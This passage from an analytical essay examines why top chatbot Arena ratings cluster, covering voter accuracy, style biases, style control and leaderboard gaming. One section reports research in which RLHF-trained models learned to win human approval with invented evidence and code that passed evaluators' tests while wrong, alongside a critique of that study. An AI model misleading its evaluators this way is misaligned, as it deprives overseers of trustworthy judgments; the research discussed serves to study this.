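Votes can also cancel out because groups of voters want different things. Suppose that 60% of English-speaking users prefer model A and 60% of all other users prefer model B. If the groups are equally large, the overall gap is zero, although each group on its own would put its favourite 70 points ahead. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) looks for this effect in about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. Scores fitted separately for each language were far more spread out than scores fitted for groups based on task, time of day or random selection. Grok 4 ranked among the top five overall but last among voters using Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew.

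Some of their other evidence is weaker. Around 70% of decisive votes had an opposite vote on the same pair of models, but this could happen without deep disagreement. If every voter had the same 65% chance of preferring the better model, 35 of every 100 votes would go to the worse model and cancel out 35 votes for the better one, which also makes 70%. Moondra and colleagues also put the top model's chance of beating the 50th at 53% when the gap was 50 points, whereas Arena's formula gives 57%. Some of their language groups contained little more than 50 votes, few enough for scores to spread widely by chance. The comparison with random groups suggests that chance doesn't explain all of the spread, but the size of the effect among the best current models is still unclear.

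Poor judgment by voters is probably not the only reason the top ratings are bunched together. The same kind of crowd, voting in the same way, finds large differences between new models when judging websites and almost none when judging conversation. Saturated prompts and developers' priorities both explain that contrast without assuming that voters have become worse judges. Neither explanation shows that voters judge strong text answers well, and the narrow range of ratings on software questions is a reason to doubt that they do.

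### Data that would separate the causes

A panel of historians could settle whether one of Goedecke's Cornwallis answers was better, and a larger version of that test could measure each term of the formula. Researchers might take 1,000 ordinary prompts from the text board, collect answers from Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.2, and show each pair to several specialists in the subject. The specialists would not know which model wrote which answer and would have enough time to check sources and run code. They could also report no meaningful difference. Ordinary Arena users would then vote on the same pairs.

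The share of pairs on which the specialists agreed that one answer was better would estimate q, and the stronger model's share of those pairs would estimate a. The ordinary users' success rate on the same pairs would be the detection rate, and their votes on the remaining pairs would show any leaning. One experiment could therefore distinguish all four situations in the table.

| Main cause | What the experiment should find |
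|---|---|
| Near-equal models | Specialists see differences but prefer each model about equally often |
| Saturated prompts | Specialists see no important difference on most pairs and find little to improve |
| Weak detection | Specialists agree on a winner and ordinary users split evenly |
| Offsetting style | Ordinary users favour the weaker model on pairs that specialists consider equal |
| Developers' priorities | Specialists find much to improve in both models' chat answers, but clear progress on longer tasks |
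| Opposed groups | Clear preferences within each language that disappear in the total |

The experiment would need to be fairly large. If only 10% of prompts separated the models, 1,000 prompts would yield 100 useful pairs. With one vote on each, an estimated detection rate of 65% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, small enough to distinguish it from guessing but not from 60%. Measuring a leaning to within 2 points would take about 2,400 votes on the other pairs. Several users would have to vote on each pair. Arena's normal design does not provide this because nearly every battle has its own prompt and voter.

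Arena could partly explain the bunching with votes it already has. It could publish the range of the top ten ratings separately for easy and hard prompts, for each major language and for decisive votes alone, using the same set of models each time. A range that grew steadily with difficulty would point to saturation. A range that stayed narrow at every level would be harder to interpret, because answers to harder prompts may also be harder to judge. To resolve that, someone would have to establish which answer was better and then check whether voters preferred it.

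## How well people can tell which of two strong answers is better

Several experiments give an idea of the detection rate by measuring how well people judge AI answers. Most differ from an Arena vote because the models are older, the judges see one answer at a time, or the judges earn more for being right. People correctly judged whether AI answers were right between about 42% and 83% of the time, depending largely on what they could check.

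### Answers to questions beyond the judge's knowledge

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people in roughly the position of Goedecke's out-of-depth voter. They recruited high school graduates who knew some mathematics, physics and chemistry, but not enough to solve problems from India's engineering entrance exam. Each participant saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, and judged whether each answer was right. Four of the eight answers were right. Participants were paid $3 for a session of about 20 minutes, plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

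People who saw only the problem and the answer did little better than guessing. Other groups also saw some kind of explanation.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Answer and a summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Answer and an argument in its favour | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
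| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |

Each group of 25 people made about 200 judgments, so the margin of error is about 7 points. The first group may have been guessing, and the last group's higher score could also be due to chance. Although Palod and colleagues call the reasoning persuasive but uninformative, in their figures the full reasoning led people to accept many more right answers and hardly any more wrong ones.

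These people judged single answers, but their accuracy can be converted into a detection rate. Suppose a voter accepts a right answer with probability h and a wrong one with probability f. Faced with one of each, the voter picks the answer that seems right, and guesses if both or neither do. The probability of picking the right one is

h(1 − f) + ½[hf + (1 − h)(1 − f)] = ½ + ½(h − f)

The detection rate equals the voter's accuracy on an even mix of right and wrong answers. The group that saw only answers would therefore have a detection rate of about 54%, the same as the struggling voters in the example at the start. Real voters might do better, because they see two answers side by side.

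### Claims that people can look up

People did much better when they could use a search engine. For *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) hired 475 people online to check individual sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The raters were right 75.1% of the time and took about 2.4 minutes per sentence. When several raters checked the same sentence, the majority was right 80.6% of the time. In a later round, raters from the same pool, by then more practised, were individually right 82.7% of the time. They also took nearly twice as long per sentence, so practice may not explain all of the improvement.

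An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time on the same sentences. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. A model can therefore be more accurate than people overall and still less accurate on an identifiable group of cases.

An Arena voter has a harder job than these raters because Jain and colleagues told the raters which sentence to check, while a voter has to notice which claim in a long answer looks doubtful. The 75% accuracy is hard to compare with the 54% for exam problems, because accuracy depends on how many of the sentences are true. If 70% were true, someone who approved every sentence would score 70%.

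*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) reports a small test in which eight annotators each compared 12 pairs of conversations and could see the background material for the question. They called 39 of the 96 pairs equally good. In the other 57, they chose the answer that an AI judge had scored as more correct 41 times, or 72%, with a 95% interval from 59% to 82%. If one answer was better in all 39 "equal" pairs, and each of those counts as half a success, the rate drops to 63%. The AI judge may also have been wrong in some of the pairs where it disagreed with the annotators.

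### Surge AI's audit of 500 votes

Surge AI re-judged 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about 4 points, but the company does not explain how it chose the votes, who reviewed them, whether the reviewers knew which answer had won, or how it treated ties.

The meaning of the 52% disagreement rate depends on how ties were counted. If Arena's voters and Surge AI's reviewers always had to pick a winner, random verdicts would disagree half the time, so the two groups would have agreed no more often than chance. But if a tie counted as a third verdict, and both groups chose each model 35% of the time and a tie 30% of the time, random verdicts would disagree about 66% of the time, so the two groups would have agreed more often than chance.

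The bleaker interpretation is hard to reconcile with earlier checks, in which experts agreed with Arena's users on well over half of the battles. Those checks included battles between very unequal models, so Surge AI may have looked at harder cases. Some disagreements may also be about taste. A reviewer who likes plain prose and a voter who likes headings can disagree about a travel plan without either being wrong.

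Surge AI sells expert evaluation, so it also benefits if people think Arena's voters are unreliable. For now, the audit is weak evidence about the detection rate. Surge AI could make it much more convincing by publishing the 500 votes with the reviewers' reasons.

### Training on human approval

The detection rate also depends on how developers train their models. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model to win approval makes its mistakes harder to spot. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people like. Usually a second model, the reward model, supplies the rewards by predicting what people would like.

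Wen and colleagues compared models' answers before and after RLHF on a reading task and a programming task, using 250 questions for each. In the reading task, 35 experienced readers saw a question about a long story, two possible answers and a model's argument for one of them. They could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right, earning $3 for a correct choice and $1.50 otherwise. In the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run the program and write tests for it, and they earned $9 for a correct decision made with full confidence.

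| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgments of arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Evaluators approved of the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were barely more correct. The evaluators spent at least as much time checking as they had before training. They took slightly longer on the trained model's programs in the programming task, and they used their full three minutes in both rounds of the reading task. They found the trained model's invented evidence more convincing, and its arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often.

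Later work has cast doubt on the training. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* re-examined the code and found that the reward models were never given the story. The model in training received so little of it that 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from the text provided. It therefore had little opportunity to learn to answer correctly, but could still learn to sound convincing. With the full story, a newer model and some other changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. The re-examination re-ran only the version with the reward model based on Arena votes, and did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

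Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a copy of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They said cutting off long texts is common in training software, and real supervisors also lack the time to check long documents. The second point is reasonable, but it does not explain why the model itself should be unable to read the story.

The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but it does not invalidate the measurements of the evaluators. In the reading task, they accepted about two-thirds of the trained models' wrong answers even though they had the story in front of them. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing, so extra votes would make a ranking less accurate. But the evaluators saw an argument for only one side, while on Arena a persuasive wrong answer may appear next to a good explanation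 of the right one. The models were also small even by 2024 standards, so the size of the effect in today's models is unknown.

### Missing knowledge

Voters may make mistakes because they lack the knowledge to judge, don't check something they could have checked, or don't pay attention. Palod and colleagues provide the best evidence that lack of knowledge causes mistakes. They chose people who could not solve the problems and paid them for correct judgments, so carelessness is unlikely to explain most of the errors.

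Wen's reading task mainly shows the effect of too little time, although it looks similar. Readers had three minutes for stories that averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. Other people with no time limit had established the correct answers, so the task was within human ability.

A voter's knowledge of the subject can matter more than general ability. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked the facts in 50 conversations. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. Another asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and distrusted the correct replies. A false belief is worse than ignorance because it can lead a voter to choose the wrong answer consistently.

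A voter who lacks knowledge could avoid doing harm by voting for a tie or not voting, but people often do not realise how little they know. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that undergraduates got 47% of 30 two-choice questions right, but their average confidence was 64%. The researchers had chosen questions that people find difficult, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary ones. AI answers can add to the problem. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people answered six hard questions about films, chosen because the AI model used in the study was likely to invent answers. Those who could consult the model were less willing to admit that they did not know, even when they were paid for accuracy.

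A firm preference is weak evidence that a voter has found the more reliable answer. For its *HUMAINE* ranking, Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, asked more than 20,000 paid participants to compare models on topics they chose themselves. Participants seldom declared a tie when picking an overall winner, but often did on "trust, ethics and safety". Prolific notes that this question may not have applied to many of the conversations.

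### Failure to check

Voters could easily find some mistakes if they looked. In an example from Surge AI, a user asked for the five best companies to work for. The winning answer listed Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Facebook and Apple and invented their positions in three published rankings, which the voter could have looked up without any expertise. In another example, a model recommended restaurants near Latham, New York, and a local Antidote rater found that most of them did not exist. A local would have been suspicious sooner, but anyone could have searched for the names.

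Of the 12 responses with factual claims in the 50 conversations from *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, nine contained at least one error. Most errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented books attributed to real authors. In two cases the user chose the option with the most mistakes. Most of the conversations were not about facts, so fact-checking would have changed only a minority of the choices.

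Jain and colleagues show that ordinary people can find many such errors when checking is their job. Nobody has shown how often Arena's voters find them. Arena could learn more by asking a random group of voters to look up one claim before they vote, then comparing their votes with other voters' on the same answers. If the first group were much more accurate, failure to check would be a major cause of wrong votes.

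### Careless votes

A careless voter may not read both answers. Huang and colleagues looked for such votes in RSI Arena, their comparison of models at a conference and online. They counted a vote only if the voter had enough time to read both answers, and they removed other votes that looked unreliable. The checks removed 23% of votes in the first round, where 1,291 of 1,685 passed, and 9% in the second.

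The study also included battles in which one answer was off-topic, to check whether voters were paying attention. Voters passed 100 of these 102 tests in the first round and 161 of 167 in the second. Most were evidently paying some attention, but passing didn't require them to notice smaller errors, such as a false date. The voters probably included many AI researchers, so Arena's own crowd may be less careful.

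Some Arena users appear to take their time before voting on web development. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) published 6,858 of these votes from users who had spent between one and ten minutes with the websites. The researchers selected the votes partly by time spent, so the data do not show how common such patience is. Voters may also spend less time on text, since reading two essays on tax law is less interesting than trying a new game or website.

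Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, estimated how much careless voters could distort a ranking. They took about 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models, replaced some with random votes, and recalculated the ranking. When they replaced 10%, Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th to 34th place and Mistral-7b-instruct fell from 36th to 41st. The third model they tested, Llama-2-7b-chat, stayed in 21st place.

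These shifts probably reflect the small number of votes more than any lasting bias. Random votes push every result towards 50%. If 10% of votes are random, a model that would have won 54% of its battles wins 53.6%, and its rating lead shrinks from 28 points to 25. With enough votes, the order should stay much the same. Here each model had only about 1,700 battles on average, so chance could easily move a model several places among close rivals.

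Deliberate cheating is more dangerous because all the false votes favour one model. When Zhao and colleagues gave 10% of the votes to a chosen model, it rose by at least four places in every case. In October 2024 they also submitted 100 automated votes to the live site and got past its bot checks. They made every vote a tie to limit the harm.

Arena cannot find careless voters just by looking for people who disagree with the majority, because careful people can disagree too. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to compare answers to open questions such as how to improve the education system. The students had clear instructions and unlimited time, yet they barely agreed. Their agreement scores ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

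### What time and money can improve

The cause of wrong votes determines which remedies could work. Suppose voters pick the better answer 52% of the time, but those able to check would be right 85% of the time if they had more time and a reward for accuracy.

| Votes from people able to check | Detection rate now | Detection rate with time and rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 72% |
| 20% | 52% | 59% |

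The two crowds look identical in today's ratings, but extra effort helps the first much more. Most voters in the second could spend longer on the answers and still be unable to tell which was better. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) gives an example in which 80 people each answered 50 questions about reasoning texts written by AI models, and got 29% right. People who took longer did no better, nor did those with a background in science or engineering.

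When voters don't know enough to judge between two strong answers, a ranking needs different voters or better information for the ones it has. Surge AI's Antidote raters work in their own fields and use prompts from their past, so they often know how the problem turned out. For example, an engineer who has already found the bug can recognise a wrong diagnosis. AI critiques and debates might also help voters who lack such experience.

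### Judging programs and web pages

People can often judge a product they could not have made if they can use it. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a voting site where users can run and edit the models' programs before voting. In one example, two models wrote code for a photo gallery. Both versions looked reasonable as text, but only one produced an attractive, working grid of pictures when run.

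The researchers tested whether seeing the results of running the code helped 15 AI judges, but they did not compare people who could run the code with people who could only read it. The judges predicted whether users had preferred one program, the other or neither, and 13 did better when they had results such as screenshots as well as the code. Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 55% to 72% on diagrams, but only from 52% to 58% on algorithms and other logical problems. This is indirect evidence about human ability, because the users had seen the programs run before they voted. A judge with the same information would agree with them more often even if the results misled both.

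Voters can see differences between two answers when they can tell from the output, before voting, whether it meets their goal. Someone who asks for a gallery knows what they want to see and will notice a blank page. A pension calculator may run smoothly, but its user cannot tell from the screen whether the number is right.

In Wen's programming task, the evaluators could run the programs, but in a pilot study they wrote only two or three simple tests for each. After RLHF, wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators tried. In one case, both the original model and the trained model wrote faulty programs. The trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's program passed all of the evaluators' tests.

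## What decides the vote when voters see no difference in substance

Voters who see no difference in substance between two answers may still prefer one, and even a slight preference that many voters share can put the weaker of two closely matched models ahead. Arena estimates some of these preferences and removes their effect from its ratings.

### How style control works

Style control extends the Bradley-Terry formula so that the expected result depends on the look of the two answers as well as on the models' ratings. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the method with four features: an answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The formula becomes

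P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

x = (Ra − Rb)/174 + 0.249 × length + 0.031 × lists + 0.024 × headers + 0.019 × bold

Each feature measures a difference between the two answers. If the answers look alike, the last four terms are zero and the formula gives the same result as the ordinary one.

LMSYS divides each difference by the two answers' total, because 20 extra tokens matter more in a short answer. A 40-token answer against a 20-token one gives 20/60, or 0.33, while 520 tokens against 500 gives 0.02. It then rescales the results so that 1 equals one standard deviation, roughly a typical difference for that feature.

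The four coefficients and the ratings are estimated together, by finding the values that make the recorded votes most probable. This method can separate the effect of length from that of quality only because the same model sometimes writes more than its opponent and sometimes less. Suppose model A wins 58% of its battles with model B when its answer is one standard deviation longer, and 46% when its answer is one standard deviation shorter. These results correspond to x = 0.32 and x = −0.16. The midpoint, 0.08, is A's advantage when the answers are equally long, or 14 rating points. The distance from the midpoint to either result, 0.24, is the length coefficient.

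If A writes the longer answer in 90% of these battles, it wins 56.8% of them overall. An ordinary fit would put A 48 points ahead, but style control reduces its lead to 14 points.

In LMSYS's data, length mattered far more than formatting.

| Feature | Coefficient | Rating points for a difference of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 5 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 4 |
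| Bold passages | 0.019 | 3 |

An answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival would win about 56% of the time. That is an average over all voters, including those who clearly saw which answer was better. If half the voters saw no difference and only they responded to length, they would have to choose the longer answer about 62% of the time to produce the same average. No study here measures undecided voters separately, so their preference for longer answers could be much stronger than the published coefficients suggest.

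### What the first adjustment changed

The 2024 adjustment left the leader, ChatGPT-4o-latest, in first place but moved several models below it. All of them are now obsolete.

| Model | Rank before | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

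On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place. Style evidently partly explains the low rankings that had puzzled Goedecke.

The method cannot cleanly separate the effects of features that usually occur together. Long answers tend to contain more lists. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111 because it then included some of the effect of length. The combined adjustment is therefore more trustworthy than the separate coefficients.

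Those coefficients can be unstable in a small sample. In RSI Arena, the study of models that AI agents had trained, Huang and colleagues estimated the same four coefficients from two rounds of votes in October 2026. The coefficient for bold text fell from 0.223 in the first round to −0.007 in the second. The coefficient for length rose from 0.169 to 0.394, though both 95% intervals were wide enough to include Arena's 2024 figure.

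Style control has been the default view on Arena since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. The narrow gaps on the November 2026 text leaderboard therefore presumably already include this adjustment. Without it, the gaps might be wider or narrower, depending on which of the leading models write longer responses.

### Tone and emojis

In April 2025, LMArena extended the method to tone. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* used a Gemini model to sort answers into five classes from "very negative" to "very positive", and also counted emojis. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. When the ranking accounted for tone and emojis, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

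Those win rates exaggerate the effect of tone because they don't account for which models wrote the cheerful answers or how long the answers were. In the full calculation, the coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one, compared with 0.238 for length. The coefficient for emojis was −0.004, practically zero. Goedecke was probably right that a friendly tone helps, but these votes don't support his suggestion that emojis win votes by themselves.

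Tone can also be correlated with correctness. In LMArena's example of a negative tone, a model scolds the user for mentioning that Sally is a girl, then concludes that she has seven sisters, when the correct answer is one. Someone who votes against that answer may dislike the scolding or the error. Users also sometimes ask for a negative tone. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time, which LMArena attributes to requests such as "Roast me".

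### The same leaning in other crowds

Other voting sites have found similar preferences. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes a ranking based on votes from users who are interrupted during their ordinary chats and asked to compare two answers. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These are raw figures, so they may partly reflect better models writing longer answers.

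Scale AI controls for length, Markdown formatting (the notation that produces headings, lists and bold text) and loading time. Users tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may see a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that something else could explain the preference.

| Model | Rank without control | Loading time only | Length only | Formatting only | All three |
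|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Scale AI's adjustment changed which model ranked first, unlike LMSYS's in 2024. The two Gemini models lost places mainly because they wrote long answers. OpenAI's o3, which often returned unformatted text, gained four places when Scale AI controlled for formatting alone.

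The largest recent analysis covers 137,293 votes on compar:IA, the French government's comparison site. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, measured vocabulary, sentence structure, length and formatting. A difference of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, or about 18 rating points. The same difference in length was associated with 8% higher odds, or about 14 points.

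The strongest stable association was with varied vocabulary, at 17%, or about 27 points. Voters can see bold text at a glance but have to read an answer to notice its range of words, so the finding suggests that they do more than glance at the layout. It doesn't show that they judged the content, because varied wording could be another attractive surface feature or a by-product of saying more.

The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places. Yet the adjustment hardly helped to predict individual votes. With formatting alone in the calculation, Zilinskas and colleagues classified 63.5% of the results correctly, and adding all the other features raised this only to 64.2%. A small preference can rearrange a ranking without explaining much about any one vote, because it repeatedly favours the same models.

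### Citations that support nothing

Citations can make an answer look reliable whether or not anyone opens them. *Search Arena* found that users of models with web access preferred answers with more citations. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations was associated with a gain of about 36 rating points (a coefficient of 0.209). A language model then checked whether the cited pages supported the claims in about 800 conversations. Users rewarded supporting and irrelevant citations about equally, with coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

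This looks like the purest form of residual preference, but the study did not add or remove citations to see whether votes changed. Answers with many citations may also cover more ground, and users may have voted for the coverage. Users were also more likely to choose answers that cited technical sites, community blogs or social media, and less likely to choose those that cited Wikipedia. In one example, the rejected answer cited Wikipedia for sports news, while the winner cited a news outlet with more recent information.

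Researchers seem less easily impressed by long answers and many citations. *SciArena* (2025) reports a length coefficient of 0.141 on a site where researchers compare answers to questions about scientific literature. The coefficient in Search Arena was 0.334. *SciArena* also found that voters preferred citations that were relevant and supported the claims. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 of these comparisons and found that researchers preferred a wider range of sources but fewer citations in total. One standard deviation more citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points.

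The researchers differed from Search Arena's users in expertise, but they also asked different questions and compared different models. The contrast still suggests that not all voters prefer answers with many citations, and that the preferences that shape a leaderboard when voters see no difference in substance depend on who votes.

Arena does not apply its usual style control to its search leaderboard. In August 2025, it noticed that style had different effects in search and made ordinary Bradley-Terry ratings the default while it studied those effects. Ordinary ratings do not remove any advantage a model gains by adding citations that don't support its claims.

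### Position and company

Some voter biases are unrelated to how an answer looks. In votes from interrupted one-model chats, Arena corrects for a bias towards the answer on the left and another towards the company whose model the user had been chatting with.

A preference for the left-hand answer does little harm to a ranking if each model appears on the left about half the time, because each model then gains from the preference about as often as it loses. Voters on compar:IA showed no such preference overall, as the left-hand model won 49.94% of decisive votes.

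A preference for the familiar company does not cancel out in the same way. Suppose it is worth 20 points, and people hold 40% of their chats with company X's models and 2% with company Y's. In battles between the two, X's model would benefit 40% of the time and Y's 2% of the time, so X would gain about 7 or 8 points on average. That is more than a quarter of the 26 points between first and tenth place on the text leaderboard. Arena's changelog does not give the size of the effect.

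This may not all be bias, either. People who regularly chat with Claude may do so because they like the way it writes, and would choose another Claude model in a blind test for the same reason. An answer from a related model may also continue the conversation more smoothly. Arena's correction removes these real preferences along with any unreasonable ones. That makes sense for a ranking meant to represent all users, since a company should not gain rating points just because more of its customers voted.

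### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta took second place on the leaderboard, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a version of its new Llama 4 Maverick designed for voters. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison reported the rank before noticing that Meta's announcement attributed the score of 1,417 to an "experimental chat version". The model that people could download was a different one.

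LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. It said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that the published answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

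| Version | Rank |
|---|---|
| Experimental | 2 |
| Experimental, with style control | 5 |
| Released | 32 |

As The Decoder points out, the difference in rank overstates the difference in score because many models had similar scores. But style control moved the experimental version down only three places, while the released version was 30 places lower. If the two versions had roughly the same underlying ability, most of the difference came from things that style control did not measure. These could include a warmer tone, more engaging phrasing, or a better understanding of what users wanted. In the last case, part of the higher rank was deserved.

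According to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, the released model ranked 15th of the 101 models on the Capabilities Index when it came out, so it was not especially weak by that measure. Its rank of 32nd on Arena is only roughly comparable, because Epoch and Arena compare different sets of models, but a lower rank on Arena is what one would expect if the released model lacked the style that voters liked.

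A company can benefit from knowing what Arena's users ask and prefer without tuning a model so openly. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a small language model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena battles. They compared each version's answers to 500 difficult Arena prompts with those of Llama 3.1 8B, using GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

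| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena prompts | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

On Arena's scale, the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% equals about 205 points, and it brought no improvement in general knowledge. The judge was a model, so human voters might have seen a smaller difference. The experiment also can't show how much of the gain came from a more appealing style and how much from practice on the right kind of request. Practice could help a good deal, because Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word the following month. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes other figures in the study, including the share of open models on the leaderboard.

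### Does style decide more votes than it used to?

Style can become more important even if voters' tastes don't change. If a model gains 43 points from writing longer answers, that hardly matters against a rival that is 200 points better in substance, but it outweighs a 20-point lead.

Across a whole leaderboard, if differences in length and substance are independent, each contributes to the variation in expected results in proportion to the square of its typical size.

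| Typical gap in substance | Share due to length, if length is typically worth 43 points | Share due to length, if it is typically worth 22 points |
|---|---|---|
| 150 points | 8% | 2% |
| 50 points | 43% | 16% |
| 20 points | 82% | 55% |

The last column shows what would happen if companies copied one another's style until the typical difference in length halved. Style's share would be smaller, but it would still grow as the differences in substance between models shrank. It would stay constant only if the differences in style shrank just as fast.

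No published study appears to have tracked over time how much of the vote among the top models depends on style. That would require repeated measurements of how strongly voters respond to style, how much the leading models differ in style, and how much they differ in substance. Data are available only for the first, and they are incomplete.

The length coefficient was 0.249 in August 2024 and 0.238 in April 2025, so voters' taste for long answers barely changed between those dates. The RSI Arena estimates from October 2026 are too imprecise to show a later change, and they come from a different group of voters. The larger rank changes on later sites don't form a trend either, because each site has its own users, models and list of features. Style control left the leader unchanged on Arena in 2024 and replaced it on Showdown in 2025. On compar:IA in 2026, controlling for formatting alone moved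 the second- and third-placed models to 15th and 24th.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) tested whether voters became worse judges by following Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models that stayed the same. Voters who chose between two answers picked the stronger model about as often at the end of 2024 as at the start. But voters increasingly rejected both answers as bad, and individual voters became stricter over time.

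This is evidence against a general decline in attention or care. It doesn't refute the claim of drift, which concerns newer pairs of models that differ less. But it complicates the idea of a saturated prompt, because an answer that users found acceptable in 2023 might not have satisfied them a year later. Users with higher standards can find differences between answers to prompts that once seemed too easy.

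Arena could measure whether style explains more of the variation in top models' ratings than it used to. For each quarter since 2023, it could fit the ratings of the ten best models at the time with and without style terms, and publish how much of the variation style and substance each explain. It would have to use the same list of style features throughout. If style's share had grown while the style coefficients stayed level, the likely reason would be that the models differed less in substance.

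### When better models also write differently

Clear writing is part of a good answer. Headings help someone find a step in a repair guide, and a full explanation is often more useful than a correct one-word answer. *compar:IA* (2026), a description of the French platform, says that bias from answer style is difficult to separate from genuine preference. A ranking with style control estimates how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting, but a chatbot's users get the answers as the model writes them.

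Style control has a good defense against this objection. Users can change a model's style by asking it to be brief or leave out headings, but no such request will make it know more. A model that trails only because its answers are plain may therefore be the better choice for someone willing to ask for a different style. This holds only if the plainness is superficial, and the votes alone do not show whether it is.

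If a model's answers are longer and more often right when it has worked through a problem properly, voters would choose them for being correct, but the adjustment for length would attribute some of those votes to length. It would then lower the score of every model that writes long answers, including those that won votes by being correct. LMSYS acknowledged this problem in 2024 and gave step-by-step reasoning as an example of something that makes answers both longer and better.

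Controlling for loading time raises the same problem. That control alone moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh on Showdown. Thinking takes time, but Scale AI found that it helped on the harder prompts, so the adjustment can also remove the benefit the user waited for.

In RSI Arena, the model that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained gave very short answers in the first round, with a median of 61 tokens, or about 45 words. After its training agent had studied the votes, the median was 508 tokens. Its rating with style control rose from 207 points below the reference model, NVIDIA's own version, to 35 below. Much of the gain was probably real, since 45 words is too short for many questions. But style control may not have removed the whole advantage of length, because it models the effect as linear in the measured difference.

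Using a single length coefficient for all prompts causes further errors. In Search Arena, the coefficient was 0.334 overall but 0.156 for simple factual questions. If a factual answer were one standard deviation longer than its rival, the overall coefficient would subtract 58 points instead of 27. The correction would therefore subtract too much from models that users mainly ask for facts and too little from other models.

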